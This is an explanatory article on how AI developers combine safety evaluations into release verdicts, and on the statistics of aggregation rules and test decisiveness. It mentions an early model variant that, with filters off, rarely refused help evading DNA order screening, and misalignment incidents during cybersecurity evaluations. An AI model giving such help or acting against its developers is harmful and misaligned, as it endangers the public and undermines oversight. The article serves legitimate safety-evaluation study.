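# Which evaluations a model release decision depends on

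## How evaluation results lead to a release decision

An evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI) model is a test or study that provides evidence about what the model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Developers of the most capable models, including Anthropic and OpenAI, run dozens of evaluations on each new model before deciding whether to release it, to whom and with which safeguards. The results inform this decision through a few verdicts. A verdict is a single conclusion drawn from many results, such as "below the capability threshold" or "risk is low".

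An evaluation is decisive if a different but plausible result would have changed the release decision. It is informational if the developer reported it but did not use it to make the decision. People outside the company can rarely tell which evaluations were decisive.

### Kinds of evaluation

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a standard scoring method, so developers can use it to compare models. The Virology Capabilities Test, for instance, consists of multiple-choice virology questions that include images. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on it, while human experts averaged 0.221, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. These are two versions of one model that differ only in their safeguards.

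In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help out of a model and judge the results. Anthropic asked experts in biological and chemical defence to work through catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5.1. They rated its help on a scale from 0 (no better than textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (the rare insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and another gave it 0.

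A human uplift study measures how much better people do with a model than without it. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, gives an example in which novices simulate the core steps of a biological attack with and without access to a model. The uplift is the difference in their success rates.

An agent task gives the model tools and a goal and leaves it to work alone. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models independently of their developers, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not establish an upper limit to the model's abilities from the tasks alone. This is called saturation: models score so high on a test that it can no longer rule out a capability. METR still judged, from all its evidence,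 that Mythos 5 probably could not automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

A safeguard test checks whether a model's protections work. Before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested whether the model would refuse requests for help evading DNA order screening. An early variant, with its external filters switched off, rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

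A developer may survey its own staff, for example by asking engineers whether the model could do a junior colleague's job. METR (2026) gathered similar evidence for its assessment of Mythos 5.1 from a questionnaire that Anthropic answered and an interview with one of its staff.

These methods differ widely in the resources they require and the strength of their evidence. Benchmarks run quickly, but the Frontier Model Forum says they often give only a partial picture. Red-teaming and uplift studies take longer and examine complex scenarios more deeply. One good uplift study may provide stronger evidence than ten benchmarks, so the number of tests behind a conclusion is a poor measure of how well supported it is.

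### Policies, thresholds and model reports

A frontier safety policy is a developer's published policy on how it will test for severe risks and respond to what it finds. The first appeared in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies committed to publishing one, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve such policies by December 2025, including those of Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish and follow such a policy.

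Nine of the twelve policies rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. Nine set conditions under which the company would halt a deployment. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and deploy a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-class specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a novel weapon.

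OpenAI's thresholds have two levels, "High" and "Critical". Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI explained that a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

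None of these descriptions contains a score. xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks in their policies, but most developers do not. Somebody therefore has to judge what a score of 0.58 on a virology test implies about whether a science graduate could make a weapon. The need for this judgment causes much of the difficulty in tracing a verdict back to its evidence.

Developers publish their evaluation results in reports with names such as system card, model card and risk report. Anthropic publishes a system card with each release and, on a separate schedule, a risk report covering all its models.

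### From result to release

The case of Mythos 5.1, whose system card Anthropic published on September 1, 2026, shows the usual order of events. Anthropic's staff and outside testers first evaluated several snapshots of the model from different points in its training. Several of the scores on weapons-related tests come from an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot, which lacked the safeguards that make the model refuse harmful requests. A model that refuses to answer scores low even if it knows the answer, so a developer who overlooked this would underestimate the danger.

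Anthropic then compared the results with its thresholds. It had decided to treat scores above 0.80 on two long virology tasks as notable, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. On a test of evading DNA screening, even the "low concern" threshold required full success with all ten target pathogens, and the model succeeded with one.

A developer can also use an earlier model as the baseline, an approach the Frontier Model Forum calls a relative capability assessment. If the new model scores consistently lower than one already judged safe enough, or scores about the same and will have the same safeguards, the developer may infer that the new one is acceptable too. If the comparison is inconclusive, developers may ask experts what currently stops an attacker and test whether the model removes that obstacle. If no obstacle seems to remain, they can simulate large parts of the attack from end to end.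 These stages often overlap.

The developer uses these comparisons to reach a verdict for each area of risk, but a score beyond the threshold does not always decide the verdict. In a test of running covert influence campaigns, a helpful-only variant of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and measured the model against simulated people. It reached firmer verdicts in other areas, treating the model as having reached CB-1 and finding that it had not reached CB-2 or the threshold for automating research. OpenAI also gives a verdict for each area, and *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its verdicts on the GPT-6.2 models in full. OpenAI rated both Astra and Sol Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, but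 rated only Astra High in AI self-improvement.

The developer then uses the verdicts to choose safeguards. Because of CB-1, Anthropic applied filters that screen conversations in real time, limits on who may bypass those filters, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and protection against theft of the model. The general public got Fable 5.1, which blocks high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while vetted users could apply for the more permissive Mythos 5.1. A developer may also go further than its verdict requires. Anthropic restricted access to the model's more sensitive biology capabilities although it found the model short of CB-2.

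Senior executives usually give the final approval to release a model, with advice from an internal safety group. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for example, reviews and approves the company's accounts of how each kind of severe harm could occur, which are the basis for its thresholds. Anthropic states that input from outside testers also contributes to its launch decisions. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to separate the staff who assess a model from the staff who build it, and to make clear who is accountable for acting on the results.

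### Many tests, few verdicts

The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is at least 210 pages long. About thirty of those pages apply Anthropic's frontier safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Another chapter, on general capabilities, covers more than thirty named tests in subjects from software engineering to health care, and nearly fifty pages deal with whether the model behaves as its makers intend. The card includes only a selection of the results, as Anthropic gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks for its separate assessment of the same model.

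A prominent evaluation result can have little chance of changing the conclusion. Anthropic had already treated earlier models as having CB-1 capabilities, as a precaution, and it treated Mythos 5.1 the same way because the new model was generally more capable. If Mythos 5.1 had scored 0.75 instead of 0.81 on the first virology task, Anthropic would almost certainly have reached the same conclusion.

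The CB-2 verdict is harder to trace to particular results. Anthropic gave four weaknesses as its reasons: the model had few novel ideas, judged strategy poorly, was poorly calibrated on technical matters and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. Red-teamers had reported much the same weaknesses. Anthropic also ran two automated tests for this threshold, one of them a biological design challenge that 57 people had taken. It also commissioned an exercise in which five teams, each with a biologist and a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists were plant pathologists. The strongest team without a plant pathologist outscored one of the two teams with one on every measure, which is some evidence that the model narrows the gap in expertise. The four reasons don't establish how much better the results of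 any one evaluation would have had to be to change Anthropic's decision.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objected that nobody outside Anthropic could see where the threshold was for the biological results of the next model in the series, asking "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". He agreed with Anthropic that the model fell short of CB-2, and thought the company's way of judging such matters mostly led to good decisions.

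Developers give some hints about which evaluations affect their decisions. Anthropic reported the DNA-screening test "for completeness" and intends to drop it. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates evaluations "used to assess" a threshold from "additional informational assessments". Outside evaluators can be more direct. METR (2026) based its view that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks primarily on one agent task and on information from Anthropic. When planning tests, Anthropic may leave out uplift trials for some models that do not advance the frontier, reasoning that the results would be unlikely to change its assessment.

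### Three meanings of "decided"

Asking which evaluations decided a release may mean asking which ones should decide it under the developer's policy. The answer, if there is one, is in the policy's text, but a policy that states its thresholds in words may not single out any particular test. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used public and private benchmarks together with expert assessments to judge whether the model had the abilities described in OpenAI's Critical threshold.

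The evaluations that the published argument relies on are a separate question. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August divides its case on misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its makers' intentions, into eight numbered claims, so a reader can look for the evidence under each. In other reports, the argument relies on an earlier verdict. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 justifies its finding that the model falls short of the CB-2 threshold largely by comparing it with Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from that model and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that kept it below the threshold. The definition of CB-2 does not mention earlier models, so the argument for Opus 5.5 depends on the verdict on Mythos 5.1 being correct.

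An argument can also cite an evaluation even if no policy makes its result decisive. Anthropic noted that findings from external testing of Opus 5.5 were consistent with its own verdict on automated research. METR (2026), which did such testing, had said that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies.

Only testimony or records from the people who made a release decision can establish what influenced them. They may have given most weight to a colleague's weeks of experience with the model, or to an event outside the planned tests. In the Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing the recent disclosure of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, not a score on one of the new model's tests.

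Occasionally an evaluation has a visible effect on a release. SecureBio sent OpenAI preliminary findings on GPT-6.2 Astra on October 30 and received updated versions of the model on November 6. OpenAI released the model on November 17. This sequence strongly suggests that SecureBio's test changed what OpenAI shipped. It is much less clear whether OpenAI would have held the model back without those changes, because every variant with the full production safeguards had refused the dangerous requests from the start.

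## Rules for combining many results into one verdict

A developer that reduces many evaluation results to one verdict is applying an aggregation rule, even if nobody has written it down. This can be expressed as v = f(x1, ..., xn), where x1 to xn are the results, f is the rule and v is the verdict. The results can be scores, expert ratings or yes-or-no answers. In the simplest case, each test either raises an alarm or doesn't, and the verdict is whether the model has a particular dangerous capability.

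Even when each test has only two possible results and there are only two possible verdicts, many rules are possible. Two tests can produce four patterns of results, and a rule assigns one of the two verdicts to each pattern, so there are 2^4 = 16 rules. Three tests allow 256 rules, and four allow 65,536 (Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou, 2025, *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*). Most of these rules make no sense in practice, such as those that give the same verdict whatever the results. Much of the theory comes from medicine, where doctors have long combined several tests for one disease.

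A rule can err by calling a harmless model dangerous (a false alarm) or by missing a dangerous one. Let a be the probability that a single test flags a harmless model, and m the probability that it fails to flag a dangerous one. The examples below use ten tests with a = 5% and m = 20%. At first, they also assume that the tests are independent, meaning that among equally dangerous models, the result of one test doesn't help predict the result of another.

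### One alarm suffices

The one-alarm rule gives the verdict "dangerous" if any test raises an alarm. Suppose the n tests are independent, and each has probability a of a false alarm and probability m of missing a danger. A harmless model passes only if no test raises an alarm, which happens with probability (1 − a)^n, so the rule gives a false alarm with probability 1 − (1 − a)^n. With a at 5%, this is 40% for ten tests and 92% for fifty. The rule misses a danger only if every test misses it, which happens with probability m^n, or about one in ten million for ten tests with m at 20%.

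Suppose that 10 of 100 models are dangerous. The ten tests would flag all 10, along with about 36 of the 90 harmless ones, so more than three-quarters of the alarms would be false. A developer could reduce the overall false-alarm rate to 5% by raising each test's threshold for an alarm until its own false-alarm rate was about 0.5%, but the tests would then miss more dangerous models.

The rule also works with graded results, where the verdict is the worst result. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) describes a method that reports the highest risk level found in any part of the assessment. A single alarming result can also start a review instead of deciding the verdict. Amazon's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), requires testers to tell senior leadership about any evaluation result that exceeds the company's critical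 threshold.

Under some rules, an alarm from any one test is enough to block a release. If exactly one test raises an alarm, that test is decisive. If two do, neither is decisive, because the release would be blocked without it. If none does, every test that could plausibly have raised an alarm is decisive. The rule works badly when one test is unreliable, because a false alarm from that test is enough to block the release. It also gives developers a reason to run fewer tests.

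### All must raise the alarm

The opposite rule is to call a model dangerous only if every test raises an alarm. This swaps the two formulas, so the probability of a false alarm is a^n and the probability of a missed danger is 1 − (1 − m)^n. For ten tests, the first is practically zero and the second is 89%. Doctors call this rule "believe the negative" and the one-alarm rule "believe the positive", according to *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*.

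An 89% chance of missing a danger is absurd for a safety rule if the ten tests all measure the same ability. The rule makes more sense when each test covers a separate step that an attacker must complete. If an attack requires design, production and delivery, and the model can't help with production, then an alarm from the design test alone does not show that the model makes the attack possible. But this reasoning fails if the attacker can get help with production elsewhere.

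Anthropic used this rule within a single test when it required Mythos 5.1 to succeed with all ten pathogens in the DNA-screening evaluation. The model succeeded with only one, so changing any single result could not have brought it to the threshold.

The policy "We will release the model only if it passes every test" follows the one-alarm rule, because one failure is enough to block the release. A policy's wording can make its rule easy to misidentify, and this one could be mistaken for a rule that all tests must agree.

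### A set number of alarms

Between these extremes, a developer can require at least k alarms from n tests. The false-alarm probability is the sum, over every number of alarms j from k to n, of C(n, j) × a^j × (1 − a)^(n − j), where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j tests from n. The probability of a missed danger is the sum, for j from 0 to k − 1, of C(n, j) × (1 − m)^j × m^(n − j). For the ten tests, this gives:

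| Alarms required | False alarms on harmless models | Missed dangers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.00001% |
| 2 | 8.6% | 0.0004% |
| 3 | 1.2% | 0.008% |
| 5 | 0.006% | 0.6% |
| 8 | below 0.0001% | 32% |
| 10 | below 0.0001% | 89% |

Requiring three alarms makes both false alarms and missed dangers much rarer than they are with any single test. Böttcher and colleagues find the same kind of improvement with only three tests. If each test has a 20% error rate for both false alarms and missed dangers, following the majority of the three lowers both rates to 10.4%. Requiring only one alarm would give false alarms 48.8% of the time and miss 0.8% of dangers, and requiring all three would reverse those figures.

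Under a rule that requires k alarms, a test can change the verdict only when exactly k − 1 of the other tests have raised one. The three-alarm rule is more accurate, but on a harmless model any given test can change its verdict only 6% of the time, compared with 63% under the one-alarm rule.

Counting alarms gives every test the same weight, so an uplift study that took months has no more effect than a multiple-choice quiz. A rule can avoid this by giving the tests different roles. Böttcher and colleagues searched all 256 rules for combining three common COVID-19 antigen tests, whose sensitivities (the share of infections they detect) were 75%, 68% and 69%. One of the best rules declared a person infected if the third test was positive or if the other two both were. It detected 85% of infections, with a false-positive rate of only 0.003%. A positive result from the third test was enough because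 that test had the fewest false positives. The rule's figures assume that the tests are independent, which Böttcher and colleagues warn may not be true.

### Correlated tests

Evaluations of the same model are rarely independent. Two virology benchmarks may contain similar questions, and a weakness in the software that runs the model can lower its score on every agent task. At the extreme, if all ten tests always agree, they are only as good as one test. Mathematicians have also worked out the widest range of error rates that any pattern of dependence could produce, and Böttcher and colleagues give the formulas. Applied to the ten tests, they yield:

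| Rule and error | Independent tests | Tests that always agree | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm: false alarms | 40% | 5% | 5% to 50% |
| One alarm: missed dangers | almost 0% | 20% | 0% to 20% |
| All alarms: false alarms | almost 0% | 5% | 0% to 5% |
| All alarms: missed dangers | 89% | 20% | 20% to 100% |

Positive correlation between tests therefore means that the one-alarm rule produces fewer false alarms but misses more dangers. It has the opposite effect when all tests must raise the alarm. Either way, the rule becomes worse at preventing the kind of error a developer would choose it to prevent.

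Even a moderate correlation between two tests makes it much more likely that both are wrong at once. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a sheep disease, gives the formulas. The probability that both tests miss a danger is m1 × m2 plus the covariance, where m1 and m2 are the tests' miss rates and the covariance measures how far their results vary together. If each test misses 20% of dangers and the correlation is 0.5, the covariance is 0.08, and the chance that both miss a danger is 12%, compared with 4% if the tests were independent. With the same correlation and a 5% false alarm rate for each test, the chance of two false alarms at once rises roughly tenfold, from 0.25% to about 2.6%.

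One kind of error can be more correlated across tests than the other. Böttcher and colleagues examined nine COVID-19 antibody tests in pairs. Among infected people, both tests in a pair were positive 1.42 times as often, on average, as independence would predict. Among uninfected people, the corresponding figure for two negative results was 0.99. A developer who checked only harmless models could therefore wrongly conclude that its tests were independent.

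When two tests are positively dependent, the second finds more of the cases the first found, and fewer of those it missed, than an independent test would, as *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains. This is a serious problem for AI evaluations because a single cause can make many of them fail together. For example, refusal training can lower a model's scores on every biology benchmark, and running more benchmarks of the same kind won't reveal this.

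Some overlap between tests is still useful. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues at Pattern Labs, 2025) recommends it because a capable model may fail one task for an accidental reason and a weak model may pass one by luck. Similar tasks help with that kind of noise, but they help much less when they all share the same cause of error.

### Weighted sums

A weighted sum puts the results on a common scale, such as 0 to 100, multiplies each by a weight and adds them up to give S = w1 × x1 + ... + wn × xn. The rule then compares S with a pass mark q. A change in one result can alter the verdict only if the change, multiplied by the weight, is large enough to carry S across q. The closer S is to q, the less weight a test needs to alter the verdict, and when S is far from q, even a heavily weighted test may not alter it.

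The main objection to weighted sums is that a good result can compensate for a bad one. Suppose a developer scores a model's danger from 0 to 100 in five areas, weights them equally and blocks any model whose average is above 50. A model that scores 100 in biological weapons and 20 in each of the other areas averages 36, so the developer would release it.

One alternative is to average only the worst result on each item. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes a system that scores models on safety and offers both this method and ordinary averaging. If a model scores 90, 80 and 10 on the same item under three conditions, mean aggregation averages all three scores, while worst-case aggregation counts only the 10. The system then averages these minimum scores across a group of items, so good results on other items can still hide a very bad result on one.

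The same dashboard can combine safety with capability through a weighted geometric mean: score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w, where s is the safety score and c is a measure of general capability. The user chooses w, from 0 (only safety counts) to 1 (only lack of capability counts). For example, one model might have a safety score of 90 and a capability score of 60, and another 70 and 20. The first model wins by 90 to 70 at w = 0 but loses by 60 to about 75 at w = 0.5, even though the test results are the same. In this case, the choice of weight affects the ranking as much as any evaluation does.

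### Stated weight and real influence

A test's weight can be very different from its influence on the verdict, although people usually read the weight as a measure of importance. In a well-known example from voting theory, which appears in Brodie's *Power in Weighted Voting Systems* (2011), three voters have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a measure needs 51 votes to pass. The same rule can be applied to three pass/fail safety tests, where the model earns a test's full weight by passing it and needs 51 points for release.

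Suppose three tests are weighted 50, 49 and 1, and a model needs a total of at least 51 to pass. It can reach that total by passing the tests weighted 50 and 49, the tests weighted 50 and 1, or all three. A test is critical in a combination if failing it would bring the total below 51. The test weighted 50 is critical in all three combinations, the test weighted 49 only in the first, and the test weighted 1 only in the second. The Banzhaf index is each test's share of these five critical positions, so it is 3/5 for the test weighted 50 and 1/5 for each of the others. The tests weighted 49 and 1 have the same influence because the rule requires a model to pass the test weighted 50 and at least one of the other two.

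Another measure, the Shapley–Shubik index, is based on every order in which the tests could be added. Each test's score is the share of those orders in which it brings the total to the pass mark. The scores are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, so the two smaller tests are again equal.

The pass mark matters as much as the weights. If it rises from 51 to 52, the test weighted 1 can no longer change the verdict, and the other two each have a Banzhaf share of 1/2. If it rises to 100, the model must pass all three tests, so they have equal influence. John Banzhaf, the lawyer the index is named after, used this kind of argument in 1965 against the voting system of a county board in New York. By his account, the six members had 9, 9, 7, 3, 1 and 1 votes and needed 16 for a majority. Any two of the three members with the most votes could reach 16, and the other three members' votes never made a difference. Banzhaf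 was wrong about the majority the board required, but the arithmetic is correct for the rule he described.

Both indices depend only on the rule, not on how likely each result is. The Banzhaf index counts every combination of results equally, as if each test were a coin toss. If every new model passes the test weighted 50, the verdict depends only on the other two tests, despite that test's index of 3/5.

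For scores on a continuous scale, the spread of the results and their correlations also matter. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) studies this for composite indicators, which combine several measures into one index, such as a university ranking. It defines a measure's importance as the average share by which the variance of the index would fall if that measure were fixed. This is Var(E[y | x]) / Var(y), where y is the index and x is the measure.

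Suppose a dean rates staff on publications, teaching and administration, weighting each one-third. If the three scores are uncorrelated and publications have seven times the variance of the others, publications have an importance of 0.78 and the other two 0.016 each, despite the equal weights. Rescaling the scores to equal variance does not fully solve the problem. If teaching and administration then have a correlation of 0.7, each has an importance of 0.66, against 0.23 for publications, and a researcher could fairly complain that publications count for only about a third as much as teaching.

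Real indices have the same problem. The four measures in the 2009 Human Development Index had weights from 11% to 33%, but Paruolo and colleagues found that they were almost equally important, at roughly 0.8 each. In the Sustainable Society Index, two components had equal weights, yet fixing one would have reduced the variance by about two-thirds and fixing the other by less than a tenth. The researchers also tested whether different weights could produce the importance that each index's makers intended. For four of the five indices tested this way, no set of positive weights could.

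A benchmark's effect on an average depends on the spread of its scores as well as its weight. Suppose a developer averages two benchmarks with equal weights, and recent models have scored between 30 and 90 on one and between 96 and 99 on the other. The gap between the best and worst scores changes the average by 30 points on the first benchmark and by 1.5 on the second. The second is saturated and hardly affects the ranking, although someone looking at the weights would think it counted for half of the verdict.

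### Combining verdicts on different risks

A release decision usually requires combining results into a verdict on each risk, then combining those verdicts into a decision about the model. The second step has received less attention. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that developers' safety frameworks focus on individual risks, while the criteria for combining them are "often absent or left implicit".

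In other industries, risk managers sometimes use weighted sums, or accept an increase in one risk if an equal or greater reduction elsewhere offsets it. It is unclear whether these methods suit AI, because a loss of privacy, a cyberattack and help with a biological weapon have no obvious common unit, and some are much harder to measure than others. According to Ziosi and colleagues, it is especially unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. Applying a one-alarm rule across risks seems safer, at least for catastrophic risks, since no improvement in privacy would make up for a pandemic. But its false-alarm rate would also rise with every risk the developer adds to the list.

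### A cheap screen before deeper tests

Developers can save effort by running a simple test on every model and a more laborious one only on models that the first test flags. HIV testing commonly works this way, as *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* describes. The first test must miss very few infections, and the second must give very few false positives.

A developer can run the second test only on models that the first test flags, and count a model as dangerous only if both tests flag it. Böttcher and colleagues show that testing in sequence this way is exactly as accurate as running both tests on every model. If a1 and a2 are the tests' false-alarm rates and m1 and m2 are their miss rates, the combined false-alarm rate is a1 × a2 and the combined miss rate is 1 − (1 − m1)(1 − m2). Suppose a benchmark misses 5% of dangerous models and flags 30% of harmless ones, while an uplift study misses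 10% and flags 5%. Together they miss 14.5% of dangerous models and flag 1.5% of harmless ones. If 10 of 100 models are dangerous, the developer needs only about 37 uplift studies instead of 100.

A screen that finds no sign of danger can settle the verdict, because the deeper test follows only if the screen finds one. If the screen misses a danger, no later test can correct the mistake. A model report may therefore omit an uplift study for a legitimate reason, provided that the screen was good enough to rule the danger out.

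The rule can fail in two ways. A screen that misses too many dangerous models lets them through without the deeper test. A saturated screen flags every model, so it saves no work and the verdict depends entirely on the deeper test.

Some screens can come back positive, negative or unclear. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* describes a rule that doctors call "believe the extreme", under which a clear result on the first test is final and only people with an unclear result take the second. The Frontier Model Forum's stages of assessment follow a similar pattern.

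### Bayesian updating

Bayesian updating produces a probability instead of a yes or no. It starts with a prior, an estimate of how likely the model is to be dangerous before any testing, and revises it after each result. The calculation is simplest with odds: a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Each result has a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that result if the model is dangerous divided by its probability if the model is harmless. For independent tests:

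final odds = prior odds × LR1 × LR2 × ... × LRn

For a test with miss rate m and false-alarm rate a, an alarm has a likelihood ratio of (1 − m) / a, and silence has one of m / (1 − a). The developer reaches a verdict by comparing the final probability with a threshold, such as 50%. Every result with a likelihood ratio other than 1 changes the probability, but it changes the verdict only if it moves the probability across the threshold. For independent tests, the logarithms of the likelihood ratios add up, so this rule is a weighted sum whose weights come from the tests' error rates rather than from anyone's judgment of their importance.

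The method goes wrong when two results are largely the same piece of evidence. If a virology benchmark has false positive and false negative rates of 20%, an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 80% / 20% = 4. With a prior of 10%, one alarm raises the odds from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 31%. If a second virology benchmark with the same error rates also raises an alarm, a developer who treats it as independent will multiply by 4 again and get odds of 16:9, or 64%.

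Now suppose that the two benchmarks measure much the same thing. Of the models that set off the first alarm, 95% of the dangerous ones and 80% of the harmless ones also set off the second. The second alarm then has a likelihood ratio of only 95% / 80%, or about 1.19, and the correct probability that the model is dangerous is 35%. With a threshold of 50%, double counting changes the verdict from "probably harmless" to "probably dangerous".

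The same mistake can make a model look safer than it is. If neither benchmark flags the model, treating them as independent gives a 0.7% probability that it is dangerous, but the correct figure is 2.3%, more than three times as high. A long list of reassuring benchmark scores therefore deserves some suspicion, unless the benchmarks would fail for different reasons.

Duplicate tests also affect weighted sums and rules that count alarms, because these rules count the same finding twice. Exact duplicates don't affect the one-alarm rule, because a single alarm is enough to trigger it.

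A developer can avoid the problem by grouping similar tests and estimating one likelihood ratio for each pattern of results in the group, but this requires data. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* shows how to check whether medical tests are independent when a reliable method exists for finding out who has the disease. No such method exists for finding out whether an AI model could help cause a catastrophe. The prior and the likelihood ratios are therefore mostly expert estimates, and the final probability can look much more precise than it is.

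### Holistic judgement

In a holistic judgement, people weigh all the evidence without a fixed formula. They can include interviews, incidents and anything else they consider relevant, and they usually give written reasons for their verdict. One can still write the verdict as v = f(x1, ..., xn), but nobody has specified f, and it may differ from one meeting to the next.

This flexibility lets a person take into account that a test was broken, that two benchmarks overlap or that an alarm matters only in combination with another result. Anthropic did something similar when it classed the manipulation result for Mythos 5.1 as inconclusive. Under a strict one-alarm rule, it would have counted against the model. Gekker and colleagues consider it difficult to combine many scores into one because the answer depends on the threat. For example, whether a model that succeeds at 5% of the tasks is dangerous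 depends on what an attacker could do with an occasional success.

When the weighting is hidden, outsiders cannot calculate which results could have changed the verdict, and the people who reached it may not know either, for psychological reasons that a later section describes. Hidden weighting also lets them explain away an unwelcome result after seeing it. Gekker and colleagues advise developers to decide, before designing any tests, whether experts will interpret the results or an automatic system will produce the verdict. They also want experts to agree on thresholds at the design stage, before those experts know which answer would be convenient.

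For every rule except holistic judgement, one can use the tests' error rates, and how the tests depend on each other, to calculate how often the rule will raise a false alarm or miss a danger. This is not possible when a panel of experts makes a holistic judgement, even with fixed thresholds. The only direct way to measure the panel's error rate is to compare many of its past verdicts with what turned out to be true, and there are few such cases for catastrophic capabilities.

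## How to test whether a verdict depends on a given evaluation

When a developer has written down its aggregation rule, anyone who knows the results can check whether the verdict depends on a particular one. They change that result, keep the others fixed and apply the rule again. In symbols, evaluation i is decisive if there is a plausible result xi′ for which

f(x1, ..., xi′, ..., xn) ≠ f(x1, ..., xi, ..., xn)

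where xi is the actual result. The answer holds only for one model and one set of results. An evaluation can be decisive for one model and make no difference to the next, even though the rule is the same.

### Overdetermined verdicts

Suppose a developer runs three tests, A, B and C, under the one-alarm rule, and only A and B raise alarms. The verdict is overdetermined because either alarm is enough to block the model. Changing any one result would leave the model blocked, so no evaluation counts as decisive under the counterfactual test, even though A and B led to the verdict and C did not.

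*Responsibility and Blame*, by the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, describes the same problem in elections. No single vote makes a difference when a candidate wins 11 to 0, but every vote for the winner does when the result is 6 to 5.

One solution is to look for minimal sufficient sets of results. A set is sufficient if it determines the verdict whatever the other results are, and minimal if removing any result would make it insufficient. When A and B raise alarms under the one-alarm rule, A's alarm is one such set and B's alarm is another, and C's result is in neither.

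Lawyers have a similar method, the NESS test, which counts an event as a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set. Halpern (2014) objects in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* that the test never defines "sufficient". If a woman drinks poisoned tea and someone shoots her dead before the poison works, the poisoning and the drinking still look sufficient for her death, but the poison didn't kill her. A written aggregation rule avoids this problem because it specifies which results are enough for a verdict.

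Chockler and Halpern also measure how far a result is from being decisive. Its degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other results that must change, without altering the verdict, before this one becomes decisive. A decisive result has k = 0 and a degree of 1. If no such changes would make the result decisive, its degree is 0. For three tests, this gives:

| Alarms needed to block | Tests that raise alarms | Minimal sufficient sets | Degree of responsibility |
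|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | {A} | A: 1; B and C: 0 |
| 1 | A, B | {A}, {B} | A and B: 1/2; C: 0 |
| 1 | A, B, C | {A}, {B}, {C} | 1/3 each |
| 1 | none | {A, B, C} | 1 each |
| 2 | A, B | {A, B} | A and B: 1; C: 0 |
| 2 | A, B, C | {A, B}, {A, C}, {B, C} | 1/2 each |

In the 11–0 election, each voter has a degree of 1/6, because five others would have to switch before one vote could decide the outcome. In the DNA-screening test, Mythos 5.1 failed with nine of the ten required pathogens. Eight of those failures would have to become successes before the remaining one could decide the result, so each failure has a degree of 1/9.

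Halpern calls the definition "admittedly naive", partly because it counts every change equally. In one of his examples, two voters support the same candidate, one with a block of eight votes and the other with a block of three. If neither can split their block, the voter with eight votes has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the voter with three has 0. If they can split their blocks, the degree for the voter with three rises to 1/2, and it would still be 1/2 if that voter had one vote and the other had 1,000. For the same reason, an evaluation's degree of responsibility can depend on whether the developer records results as scores or as passes and fails.

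The order of events also matters. If executives block a model on Monday because of A's alarm, B's alarm on Wednesday played no part in the decision, although it would have been enough by itself. Halpern points out that an analyst can tell two such causes apart only with a fact that differs between them, such as which side of a body a bullet entered. For a release decision, a dated record of the verdict would provide that fact.

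### Plausible changes

Almost any evaluation would be decisive if every imaginable result counted. Halpern gives the example of a patient who stays ill because his doctor forgot to treat him. The hospital's 99 other doctors could also have treated him, but few people would call their inaction a cause. Halpern's solution is to rank situations by how normal they are and ignore changes that lead to a less normal one. He admits that this lets an analyst deny almost any cause by choosing a convenient ranking. A developer has the same freedom in choosing which results count as plausible, so it should set the ranges of plausible results before it sees the scores.

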